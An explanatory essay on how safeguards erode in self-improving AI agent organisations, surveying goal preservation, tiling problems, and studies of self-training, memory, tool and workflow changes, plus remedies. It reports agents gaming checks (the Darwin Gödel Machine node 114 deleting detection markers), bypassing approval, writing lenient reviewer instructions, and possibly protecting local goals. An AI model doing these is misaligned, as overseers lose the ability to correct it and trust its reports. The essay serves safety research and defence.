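Once coders write the prompts for new coders, each prompt is a rewrite of an earlier one. Suppose each rewrite independently has a 1% chance of dropping the line "never write patient names to a log file", and a lost line never returns. The chance that the line survives 100 rewrites is then $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

A check can greatly slow the loss. Suppose a program compares each new prompt with the previous one and, when the line is missing, restores it nine times out of ten. The chance of losing the line in each rewrite then falls to 0.1%, and its chance of surviving 100 rewrites rises to about 90%. But in a self-improving organisation, the coders may rewrite the check as well. If each rewrite also has a 1% chance of permanently disabling the check, the line's chance of surviving 100 rewrites is only about 68%.

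### When losses aren't independent

These figures are based on the assumption that every rewrite carries the same, independent risk. In practice, a language model that drops one rule to save space will probably drop others for the same reason. Suppose a prompt contains 20 safeguards, each with a 99% chance of surviving a rewrite. After 100 rewrites, an average of 7.3 will remain, whether or not the losses are independent. If they are independent, the chance of keeping all 20 is about two in a billion. If all 20 are always lost together, the chance of keeping them all is 37% and the chance of keeping none is 63%.

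One loss can also lead to another. Without the rule about patient names, the step that searches the logs for names looks like a waste of time, so a later rewrite may delete it.

Some safeguards are also more fragile than others. Suppose 90% of them are never lost, while each of the rest has a 10% chance of being lost in each rewrite. The average loss in the first rewrite is still 1%, but after 100 rewrites 90% of the safeguards remain, and most of the losses occur in the first 20. An engineer who extrapolated from the first rewrite would be far too pessimistic.

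Finally, the model may add a lost rule back, because it learned in training that medical records are private. If it does so in 5% of the rewrites where the rule is missing, the rule will be present about 83% of the time in the long run.

### Would a capable system protect its goals?

All of this assumes that nothing in the system tries to keep its aims the same. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently capable system would try to preserve its goals, because it would judge any proposed change to them by the goals it has now. A book lover, for example, would resist being changed into someone who enjoys burning books, because that person would destroy what the book lover now wants to preserve.

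Suppose a coder wants to close as many tickets as possible and can choose its own next version. The present version closes 100 tickets a week. One candidate has the same goal and would close 120. Another aims to produce correct bills and would close 95, because it would spend time on bills that the tester doesn't check. The coder picks the candidate that would close 120.

Protecting a goal is an instrumental aim, meaning that it helps achieve something else. The coder can protect its goal without valuing the goal's survival for its own sake or being told to protect it. Staying in use can also be an instrumental aim, since a coder that the company has deleted can't close tickets. Omohundro described these as tendencies that would be present unless specifically counteracted.

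The argument holds only if the system has a goal, rather than just habits, that guides its choices between versions of itself. It must also foresee how changing that goal would affect its later actions, and have some influence over the change. Even then, the goal isn't fully protected. If the candidate that aims at correct bills were so much more capable that it closed 125 tickets, the coder would choose it and give up its own goal.

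The argument also doesn't cover everything that people want to preserve. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a "quantilizer", which limits the damage from a flawed score by not always taking the best-scoring option. Suppose a planner picks at random from the best-scoring tenth of a trusted set of plans. If plans in that set score 0.5 points too high on average, the planner's choice will score at most 5 points too high on average. But a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. The limit is part of how the planner chooses, not part of its goal, so repeated redesign could remove the limit while leaving the goal intact.

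### Trusting a more capable successor

A system that wants to keep its goals may still not know how. It has to trust a successor to use greater intelligence to pursue those goals, without being able to predict exactly what the successor will do. Reasoning about a successor in this way is called Vingean reflection. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to planning a drive through an unfamiliar city, where the driver chooses the route in advance and trusts their later self with the details.

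It is hard to justify that trust by logic alone. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It knows that whenever the successor acts, the successor will have a proof that the action is safe. To conclude that the action really is safe, the agent has to accept that if there is a proof of safety, the action is safe. Löb's theorem restricts this step:

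$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

Here $P$ is a statement such as "this action is safe", and $\Box P$ means that $P$ can be proved from the agent's axioms. According to the theorem, the agent can prove that $\Box P$ implies $P$ only if it can already prove $P$. It would therefore have to prove the safety of each action itself, which defeats the purpose of building a successor. If it instead adopted "$\Box P$ implies $P$" as an axiom for every statement $P$, its reasoning would become inconsistent, and it could prove that any action was safe.

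Trusting later versions of itself without a reason leads an agent to a different problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent must press a button once, on any day. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version will press the button, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and none ever presses it.

Researchers call the problem of avoiding these failures the tiling problem, because each agent should be able to approve a successor that can approve the next, like tiles laid end to end. Demski and Garrabrant report solutions only for limited kinds of decision-making, such as agents that accept any result above a threshold. Coders that run on language models don't prove theorems about their successors, so they would have to rely on tests, which can miss a changed goal in the same ways an engineer's tests can.

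Demski and Garrabrant also point out that an agent may not fully understand its own goals. If it can't write down exactly what it wants, it can't check that a successor wants the same thing. They see no deep difference between building a successor and continuing to learn, so a system could lose its goals even if it never deliberately redesigned itself. These difficulties weaken Omohundro's prediction, because a capable system may want to keep its goals stable and still fail.

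### Whose goals get protected

Omohundro's argument applies to whichever part has the goal, which may be a single agent rather than the whole organisation. If a coder aims to close tickets and the company asks it to write a better prompt for all the coders, the same reasoning would lead it to keep its own aim in the new prompt. It would also have a reason to oppose a new tester that caught more wrong bills.

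This could make local goals last longer than the organisation's limits. Suppose the rule about patient names has a 1% chance of disappearing in each rewrite, while the coder always puts its own aim back. After 100 rewrites, the aim is certain to remain, but the rule has only a 37% chance of surviving. The rule could be lost without anyone attacking it, if nobody in the organisation protected it.

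One objection is that many sub-agents are short-lived and keep no memory. A coder may exist for only one ticket, with no later self whose goals it could protect. If it wants only to close that ticket, it gains nothing from influencing the next prompt, which seems a strong reason to doubt that it would try to preserve itself.

The objection is weaker if the goal extends beyond the ticket. A coder that wants the organisation to close as many tickets as possible could care about the next prompt even if it expected to stop running in ten minutes, just as a person can write a will. It also needs only one opportunity to influence that prompt, such as the ticket that asks for a new one. And a sub-agent without memory can still leave notes, tools and instructions that later ones will use. Engineers should look at how far ahead a sub-agent's goal extends and what it can leave behind, as well as how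 long it runs.

A coder with no goal could have a similar effect if its prompt happened to make it copy certain lines faithfully. To show that a part protects a goal, one would need to see it preserve the goal in several different ways, especially when doing so puts the part at a disadvantage.

### Four ways that self-improvement reduced safety

Shao and colleagues measured how safety changed when agents modified their model, memory, tools or workflow. Most of their experiments compared an agent before and after the modification, on tasks it had not learned from.

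Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model trains itself by setting coding tasks and then solving them, reduced the share of harmful requests that four models handled safely. On a standard set of 400 requests, for example, the share handled safely by a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 64.0% to 59.5%. The loss was much larger for requests to write malicious code. The refusal rate for these fell from 31.3% to 0.6% in one model and from 32.5% to 5.0% in another.

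Shao and colleagues also repeated the self-training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, as one would expect from many small losses. The self-generated tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful, so the models seem to have lost a safeguard as a side effect of practising something else. Two of the four started as "base" models, which developers haven't yet trained to act as assistants, so they had less of a safeguard to lose.

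SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, changed in a similar way after it trained on tasks chosen to match its abilities. (It is a different system from the coding agent SE-Agent.) After this training, it carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused. Its rate of unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% overall and from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, though it fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tests meant to keep out bots. The overall rise is more reliable than the figures for each kind of task, because there were only 140 cases across ten kinds.

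**Memory.** SE-Agent carries forward strategies from its past work. Shao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, for three rounds of ordinary software problems, then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Without the memories, it had refused 159 of them (99.4%) and fully succeeded at one. With the memories, it refused 87 (54.4%), fully succeeded at 33, and neither refused nor succeeded at the other 40.

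If each of the three rounds removed the same share of refusals, about 82% survived each round, and at that rate another seven rounds would lower the refusal rate to around 13%. But Shao and colleagues tested the agent only before the first round and after the last, so a single piece of advice could have caused the whole loss. A long block of coding advice might also weaken refusals whatever its content.

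In another experiment, remembered successes led agents to repeat actions that had earned good feedback, even when this harmed the user or the company. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings. In one case, reassurance had earned a medical agent good ratings, so it told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best past ratings over the user's or company's interests in more than 60% of cases. Without memory, none of the models behaved unsafely. The experiment shows that a misleading history can change what an agent does, but not how often agents would accumulate such a history by themselves, since the researchers wrote it.

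They also let a customer service agent build its own history over 100 rounds. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Some time in the previous ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. Because a single event caused the collapse, an estimate based on the first 50 rounds would not have predicted it. The test used only ten questions at a time, but the agent's logs support this explanation.

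*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studied agents that reused experience while working in simulated homes and on websites. Harmful requests succeeded much more often soon after self-improvement began, and the success rate then levelled off without falling back. This resembles the example in which fragile safeguards disappear early and sturdier ones remain, although safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

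**Tools.** Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and could lead the agent to write a tool. The second was similar but carried a security risk. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack archives, then use it on one designed to overwrite a system file. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, with a range from 56% to 76%. In about half of these failures the tool itself was unsafe, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

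One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which could be used to identify patients. This is an ordinary mistake that reuse made worse. Without a comparison group of agents that wrote a new tool each time, it's hard to tell how many of the failures came from reuse.

Agents were even worse at noticing malicious code in software from the internet. The best model refused only 27 of 371 infected projects. But this measures vigilance at a single moment, not change over time.

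AFlow revised a coding workflow 20 times to improve its results on programming problems. The share of requests for malicious code that the workflow refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final version made three separate attempts at each task, then combined them into one answer. Although this design looked harmless, the combining step tended to favour more detailed attempts, even when they were more harmful.

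Combining answers can reduce refusals, just as working round objectors can. If the last step uses any answer that isn't a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the attempts are independent, that would happen 4.8% of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. The attempts were probably not independent, since the same model was answering the same request, so the close match may be partly luck.

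### How well the remedies worked

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of these problems. They gave the self-trained model further safety training, and they prompted SE-Agent to treat its memories only as reference and decide independently. In the workflow, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety when combining the answers.

| What had changed | Measure | Before | After self-improvement | With the remedy |
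|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Absolute-Zero, 7 billion parameters) | Harmful requests handled safely | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Malicious coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Malicious coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The remedies recovered about 72% of the loss for the model, 28% for the memory and 24% for the workflow. The reminder about memories also reduced the share of cases in which agents followed past ratings to someone's detriment, from 71.8% to 51.4%. The limited size of this reduction might suggest that missing information wasn't the whole problem, but the reminder was general and didn't tell the agent which memories were misleading.

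Instructing one model to assess safety before accepting outside software raised its refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0%. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues suggest automatic scans and a second check whenever an agent reuses a tool in a new setting, but they didn't test either.

### Separating self-improvement from chance

Before-and-after averages can't show why an agent failed on a particular occasion. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to find the causes of individual failures by pairing each self-improving agent with one that ran on the same model but never updated itself.

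The agents were personal assistants to a fictional woman and had 89 linked files covering areas such as her email, calendar, finances and health. Each self-improving agent could change one kind of component: its standing instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools and skills. Das and colleagues wrote 48 sequences of ten tasks. In the first five tasks, the agent received feedback and could update itself. They then switched off updating and tested the agent's safety on the other five. The feedback covered whether the agent had completed a task but not whether it had acted safely, much as the billing company's coders lose no points for a leak.

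To build a sequence, Das and colleagues kept only safety tests that the non-updating agent passed. An automated search then revised the tasks to find cases where the self-improving agent failed and the non-updating agent didn't. Finally, a language model judged whether an earlier update had led to each failure, and Das and colleagues counted only the failures it scored at least 4 out of 5.

The self-improving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests in this way, while their partners failed none. The partners' zero comes from the search, which looked for tests they would pass, so it isn't evidence about how often ordinary agents fail. Such a search can find these results even if updates make no difference. Suppose each agent independently fails any test 25% of the time. There is then about a 19% chance that the self-improving agent fails a given test and its partner passes. With six versions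 of the test to choose from, the chance of finding at least one such result is about 71%.

The results for every version that the search tried are more informative. The self-improving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), compared with 833 (24.3%) for their partners. In 514 cases only the self-improving agent failed, and in 242 only its partner did. These counts should be about equal if updates had no effect, so the difference is strong evidence that updating made failures more common, though the search targeted this difference and many of the versions were revisions of the same task. For those reasons, the gap of 7.9 percentage points does not estimate how much less safe such an agent would be in everyday use.

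Agents that could change their tools and skills failed most often, in 55.8% of the 240 selected tests, compared with 38.8% for agents that could change their standing instructions and 37.1% for those that could change their memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only when asked, instead of by default. Task completion on the selected tests rose from 35.7% to 47.2%, so the updates were often useful as well.

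The saved updates make some of the failures easy to follow. One agent gave itself a permanent instruction to include insurance numbers in all paperwork. Later the user asked it to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner, in a request that also asked for insurance numbers and banking details. The agent sent him her insurance number, bank account number and balance. Its partner handled the same request safely, which suggests that the update had weakened the first agent's judgement about who should receive such details. Another agent replaced the need for approval with an assumption that someone had already delegated the authority. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a related process, in which an agent succeeds by unsafe means and saves the method as a skill.

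Das and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5. The self-improving agents recognised a safety limit and overrode it in 39.2% of cases, compared with 20.8% for their partners. So some agents still knew about the limit but gave it less weight. This is worse than forgetting the limit, because restating it may not be enough to correct the behaviour.

With this comparison, researchers can attribute failures only to self-improvement as a whole. To attribute them to a particular update, they would need to compare the agent with one identical except for that update, and Das and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. In the dinner example, engineers could delete only the line about insurance numbers and repeat the request 20 times.

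### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The experiments described so far were designed to look for harm, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine is an attempt to build a better coding agent by letting it rewrite its own code. It is named after the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025) replaced the proof with a test, because most changes can't be proved beneficial in practice.

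The machine starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies its failures, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The underlying language model never changes, and the agents can't alter the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

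After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, another test, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had developed more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and select the best. Most of the gain seems genuine, because the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never encountered, and also did much better than the original when Zhang and colleagues gave both a different language model.

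The paper reports no evidence of harmful behaviour in these agents, which ran in isolated environments under human monitoring. But neither score measured safety, so the rise to 50% doesn't show whether any safeguards changed along the way.

In a separate run, the machine tried to stop the language model from making up tool use. When the model had a lot to read, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and results that were both imaginary. For example, it might write that all the tests had passed when it hadn't run any. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers into its own text, where a checking program could find them. They scored each agent on three SWE-bench problems, with a maximum score of 2.

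One variant, node 114, reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The checking program then found nothing because the model had no markers to copy, but the model could still invent tool results. Another variant, node 96, scored 1.67 by making real progress, such as deleting imaginary tool use from the text. A program that kept only the highest scorer would have chosen node 114.

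This resembles EURISKO's rule H59, which raised its own rating by changing the records. The case is clear evidence that a change can raise a score without solving the problem, but weaker evidence that the agent meant to cheat. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agent, and its edit replaced the markers with a tidier format, which a programmer might have done without thinking about the score. But they also report, without giving figures, that such tricks were more common when agents could read the checking program, which suggests that some agents used what they knew about the score.

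Some other systems have fewer limits on what they can change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes, guides its search by how well whole families of descendants perform. This could help it find agents that are good at improving themselves, but it could also favour any trick that raises descendants' scores and is reliably inherited.

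### Has any of these agents shown a local goal?

The falling refusal rates show that safeguards were lost. An agent that stops refusing to write malicious code may only have become more inclined to do whatever it is asked, without having any goal that the code would serve. The refund agent and node 114 are better candidates for having goals of their own, because their behaviour raised a rating or a score at the expense of what people wanted. But each had found only one way of doing so, and nobody tested whether it would find another.

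The company could make refunds impossible and see what the refund agent does about its ratings. If it went back to ordinary service, that would suggest it had learned a habit. If it started offering unauthorised discounts or pressing customers for five stars, but only where this was likely to raise its rating, that would be good evidence of a local goal. Zhang and colleagues could similarly put the markers in code that node 114's descendants can't edit, and see whether the descendants find new ways to evade the check.

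The company would need a further test to find out whether an agent protects such a goal. It could ask the refund agent to write instructions for its replacement, and tell the agent that customers will no longer rate the service. An agent that cared only about its own ratings would have no reason to pass on the preference for refunds. If the refund agent passed it on anyway, it might be protecting a goal or just copying its old notes. To help distinguish the two, the company could let the agent choose between several replacements, including some that lack the preference but are better at the job.

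## Ways to keep parts working for the whole

Testing the refund agent for a local goal could take weeks, but the company can act sooner because most remedies work whether a part's behaviour comes from a goal, a habit or a missing instruction. These remedies change which parts may vary, what gets copied, what gets scored or who enforces the rules.

| What the company changes | Remedies | Problem they address |
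|---|---|---|
| What may vary | Fixed rules, tests and permissions | Rewriting that loses safeguards or alters the score |
| What gets copied | Restarts from a checked copy, selection of whole organisations | Bad lessons in memory, parts that gain at one another's expense |
| What gets scored | Tests of the assembled organisation, difference rewards, property rights like the Hayek machine's | Parts that score well but harm the product |
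| Who enforces the rules | Independent reviewers, agents that exclude rule-breakers | Breaches that automatic checks miss |

### Fixing some parts

The line "never write patient names to a log file" had a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. If the company keeps the line in a file that only two engineers can edit, and a program adds it to every new prompt, it will survive any number of rewrites. The company can use the same restriction to protect the tester and the program that compares variants. The protection has to come from permissions, because instructions didn't stop node 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine from removing its markers.

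The main drawback of keeping a part fixed is that it can't improve. A tester from January has no check for a tax rule that changes in June, and if one of its checks is wrong, the coders' prompts can adapt to the mistake throughout the year. People therefore need a way to update the fixed parts, and it should be slower and more careful than the weekly contest. That extra care limits how many parts they can keep fixed.

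A fixed rule can also stop working when the system around it changes. Suppose the coders replace the log files with a tool that stores "event records". Every prompt still contains the rule about log files, but names now end up in the event records, which the rule doesn't cover. Giving the coders invented patients to work with would be safer, because then nothing they write during development can contain a real name.

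Another option is to use parts that have no goals. In the house-building example, Demski and Garrabrant consider searching through possible staircases instead of creating a sub-agent that cares about stairs. However, a powerful search may still produce an inner optimiser.

### Restarting from a checked copy

A sub-agent with fixed instructions can still learn bad lessons on the job, but regularly restoring its original memory limits how long they last. Suppose each ticket has a 0.1% chance of leaving a lasting bad lesson in a coder's memory, like the one the refund agent learned. Over 1,000 tickets, the coder will on average handle about 37% of them with such a lesson in memory. If the company restores the original memory every 50 tickets, this falls to about 2.4%.

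Shulman (2010) developed a version of this idea for emulated minds (software copies of human brains) in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims. Such a group could save one emulation, give copies of it psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect their software. If the copies seemed loyal, the group could put fresh ones to work and delete each after a limited time, before experience changed its values. For a longer job, it could save a new version that had learned what the job required, and copy that one. His seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, covered intelligent programs in general.

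Restarting is much easier with language-model coders, which can begin every ticket from the same model and prompt, but they lose useful lessons along with bad ones. The company can avoid this by saving a new version after a coder has learned something, but it then has to check that version. A restart also can't remove a bad lesson that a coder has already written into the shared tools and notes. Still, it may restore more than retraining does, since further safety training recovered only part of what one self-improving model had lost.

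Copies also share any flaw that the checks missed. Suppose a coder has a 10% chance of having such a flaw. The chance that four coders all have one is 0.01% if they are independent, but 10% if they are copies of the same coder.

Restarting preserves whatever aim the saved copy has, including a bad one. Shulman saw a similar danger for whole societies. Fresh copies of one saved mind could staff a police force or a bureaucracy without ideological drift, which could protect a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that storing whole minds digitally would prevent the corruption of information passed down the generations, and that institutions could become extremely stable around any of a wide variety of values.

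Competition may also discourage restarts. Shulman expected that competitive pressure could force nearly everyone to adopt any alterations that made emulations more productive but also more likely to change their values. A billing company that wipes its coders' memories could similarly lose clinics to a rival that doesn't. His paper is a short theoretical sketch, so it is better evidence that the method is coherent than that it would work.

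### Testing the assembled organisation

A part can pass its own tests and still make the product worse, as the coder that rewrote the date tool did. The most direct remedy is to put each new version into the full organisation and test the finished software. With four kinds of part and four new versions of each, this takes 17 builds a week, including one of the unchanged organisation, instead of the 625 needed to test every combination.

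If the company adopts a new planner, coder, tester and tool on the same Friday, it will run an organisation that wasn't among those 17 builds. Changes that are harmless separately may do harm together, as with the reports with postcodes and birthdays. The company should therefore build and test the winners together before using them.

A slow decline is harder to detect. If the software meets 60 of 100 requests and the count normally varies by about 5, nobody will notice a change that lowers it by 1. Twenty such changes would reduce the count to 40. To catch this, the company can keep a copy of the original organisation and give it and the current version the same new requests every month, instead of comparing each version only with last week's.

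The company also shouldn't leave this testing to the coders. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AIs are very reluctant to test whether something works end to end, and do it surprisingly badly even when told to. They prefer narrow tests they can be confident of passing. The author guesses that training penalised failed tests, but thinks poor engineering judgement is probably part of the explanation too.

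Whole-system tests are weakest against rare failures. An organisation that leaks a patient's name on 1% of requests has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test requests without a leak. Testing also works best when failures occur at random, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that a deceptively aligned part could behave well until its failure would do the most damage.

A program that should only ever print 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe, illustrates the limits of testing. If nobody can understand the code, the only evidence that it is safe is a long run of 1s. But some faulty programs print 1s for an enormous time before the first 0, and the longest such delay grows with the length of the program faster than any computable function. This is a worst case, and ordinary tests can still be useful, but no practical amount of testing can by itself prove that an arbitrary program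 is safe.

### A tester and coders that improve at different speeds

A tester that works well today may stop working well as the coders improve. Suppose 90 of 100 bills are right and the tester catches 9 of the 10 wrong ones, so 91 bills pass. The weekly contest then improves the coders for a year while the tester stays the same. By the end, 93 bills are right, but the tester catches only 1 of the 7 wrong ones, so 99 pass. Passes have risen by 8, but correct bills have risen by only 3. The tester's catch rate has fallen from 90% to 14% because the contest removed the errors the tester could detect but kept many that it couldn't.

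Demski and Garrabrant call a design robust to relative scale if it doesn't rely on its parts being similarly powerful. They advise that an agent with intelligent parts shouldn't depend on outsmarting them unless there is strong reason to think it always can. A part can also be too strong for the system's good. Their example is a generative adversarial network, where one network produces fakes, such as images, and another tries to tell them from real ones. If one becomes too good, training can fail because there is nothing left to learn from. In the billing company, a much stricter tester might fail every ticket, so all five prompts would score zero and the program would have to choose at random.

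Some checks work however capable the coders become. For example, a fixed script can confirm that three visits at $40 come to $120. But a script can't tell whether a patient would understand the bill, so the company still needs a tester with some judgement. A design should also fail safely when a part becomes weaker, for example by releasing no software if the tester crashes.

For those cases, engineers can measure whether the tester is keeping up with the coders. They might plant 50 known faults each week and stop updating the coders whenever the tester catches fewer than 40. This keeps the coders from improving faster than the tester, but it works only if the planted faults resemble the real ones.

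Companies could also try to keep the tester always more capable than the coders. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, suggests reserving some of the most capable models for monitoring, as doctors reserve certain antibiotics so that bacteria have less chance to adapt to them. The billing company would then have a better tester but couldn't use its best model as a coder. This would still rely on the tester outwitting the coders, so it would fail if the company misjudged which model was more capable.

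### Who sets up the review

A coding agent can finish a ticket, start a second copy of the model as a reviewer and tell it what to look for. The Redwood Research author found that a separate reviewer's account is usually mostly accurate, but that AIs that set up their own reviews sometimes write instructions that make the reviewer much less critical. He tentatively attributes this to the AIs' general tendency to play down problems.

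The weekly contest could strengthen that tendency. Suppose 10 of 100 pieces of work have faults. A review with strict instructions finds 8 of them, but one with mild instructions finds only 3. A coder that writes strict instructions then passes 92 times, and one that writes mild instructions passes 97 times. If the program counts passes, mild instructions will spread even if no coder intends to mislead anyone.

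Someone other than the coder should therefore set up the review. Even then, the coder's own description of the work can mislead the reviewer. In the Redwood author's experience, this occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer exactly what type of cheating to look for, and reviewers missed cheating much more often without such a warning. Their ratings could also be poor guides to real progress, because runs that cheated and exaggerated accomplished less but looked better.

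Prompts and reviews designed for the specific problem resolved about 80% of one aspect of it and about 50% of another. Designing them took human judgement, and he expects a general-purpose method to do worse. When the system doing a project also ran regular reviews to decide what to work on next, even separate reviewers seemed somewhat worse at judging the project. He suspects that work shaped to satisfy one review process also looks better to another, which would be a case of Goodhart's law.

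These are one researcher's impressions, mostly of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on hard tasks whose results are difficult to check. He doesn't think the models had coherent goals of their own, and suspects their behaviour came from a mixture of habits that did well in training. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year, though he expected it to persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about the results.

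### Agents that restrain one another

Hendrycks proposes that cooperating AIs band together to stop any AI that exploits the others or tries to seize control. He takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups restrain would-be rulers by uniting against them. Hendrycks calls this group of AIs a Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for a state powerful enough to keep the peace. Honeybee workers police one another in a similar way.

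At the billing company, the other coders could refuse to use a tool that one of them had changed to suit itself. They would notice the damage sooner than an engineer, because it would break their own code. They have less reason to notice a leak of patient names, which doesn't affect their code.

Hendrycks describes several ways the proposal could fail. A Leviathan works only while no single agent is stronger than all the others combined, and power often becomes highly concentrated. The AIs might also collude against people, and helping them to cooperate would then be catastrophic. He therefore thinks the group must remain dependent on humans. But he admits that people may have little to offer advanced AIs, and that competition would favour AIs that manage without people. In his view, a Leviathan replaces the risk from a single agent with risks from the whole system.

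Agents can spread bad conduct as well as restrain it, so collusion is a practical concern. Chassang quotes the reasoning of one agent in the Hugging Face attack, which recognised that the attack was outside its task but decided to continue because its peers were doing it. Another agent considered the group's actions clearly unethical and refused. Four coders that run on the same model may be especially likely to make the same mistake, and then none of them would object.

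### A simulated economy of farms

Chassang, an economist at Princeton, built a simulation to see whether agents that refuse to deal with rule-breakers can keep a population working for people. Each of 100 farms grows either barley or hops, and two farms must trade to make beer. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna makes every farm's decisions according to a short list of written principles, which Chassang calls its constitution. Each farm decides how much of its beer to give to humans and invests the rest in expansion.

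Forty farms die in every round. Surviving lineages that have invested more are likely to fill more of the empty places, and their new farms inherit their constitutions. A farm that gives beer away therefore tends to leave fewer descendants. Giving doesn't help the other farms either, so a generous group has no advantage over a selfish one.

The model also changes the constitutions each round. Each farm has a 25% chance of having one principle rewritten from scratch, based only on what happened to that farm in that round. The model then revises every farm's whole constitution, with instructions to preserve what is there but add useful observations, such as which seeds grow best. A constitution can have at most ten principles of up to 50 words each.

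Chassang started all 100 farms with the same constitution and ran each of four constitutions ten times, for 100 rounds:

- **Altruists** give at least half their beer to humans and trade with anyone.
- **Altruistic enforcers** also refuse to trade with farms that don't commit to giving at least 40%.
- **Norm enforcers** also refuse farms that lack such a trading rule or don't require their partners to have one.
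- **Pragmatic norm enforcers** have similar rules, but give less and trade more freely when giving is rare.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
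| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

These figures cover the whole of each run. Giving collapsed quickly among the altruists and lasted longer among both kinds of strict enforcer. The norm enforcers kept giving longest, but their giving then fell more steeply. In rounds 80 to 100, all three populations gave only about 6% of their beer. The norm enforcers' refusals also reduced trade so much that humans got hardly more beer from them than from the altruistic enforcers. Many farms were still refusing trades at the end, although the giving that these refusals were meant to protect had already collapsed.

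### Why enforcement collapsed

Under the altruistic enforcers' rule, a farm that keeps giving but starts to trade with anyone loses nothing, because no other farm checks whether it enforces the rule. As such farms become common, selfish farms find more partners.

The norm enforcers' extra rule closes this gap, but only while they are numerous. In Chassang's mathematical version, a fraction $u$ of the farms is selfish and the rest are norm enforcers that give away a fraction $s$ of their beer. Each type ends up trading only with its own kind, so the average amounts they invest in expansion are

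$$g_{\text{enforcer}} = (1-s)(1-u), \qquad g_{\text{selfish}} = u$$

Suppose $s$ is one half. If 20% of farms are selfish, an enforcer invests 0.4 on average and a selfish farm 0.2, so the selfish farms die out. If 40% are selfish, the enforcer invests 0.3 and the selfish farm 0.4, so the enforcers die out. The two types invest equally when a third of the farms are selfish. It therefore takes a smaller disturbance to move the population from all enforcers to all selfish than to move it back. Chassang proves that if mutations are rare but never stop, a large population spends almost all of its time in the selfish state.

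That theorem describes the very long run and doesn't by itself explain a collapse within 100 rounds. By the paper's formula, the descendants of one selfish farm among 50 would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of taking over. Frequent rewriting is a more likely cause, since it can create many selfish farms at once.

Rewriting might have produced most of the final decline without selection. If each of the ten possible principles is equally likely to be rewritten, the one about giving beer has a 2.5% chance of being rewritten each round. Averaged over rounds 80 to 100, about 10% of lineages would still have the original principle. If those farms gave half their beer and the others gave none, humans would receive about 5%, close to the 6% in the simulation. The match may be partly luck, since a rewritten principle can still mention humans. Chassang would need runs in which farms multiply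 at random to separate the effects of rewriting and selection. But every constitution faced the same rate of rewriting, so the differences between their results are evidence that the trading rules mattered.

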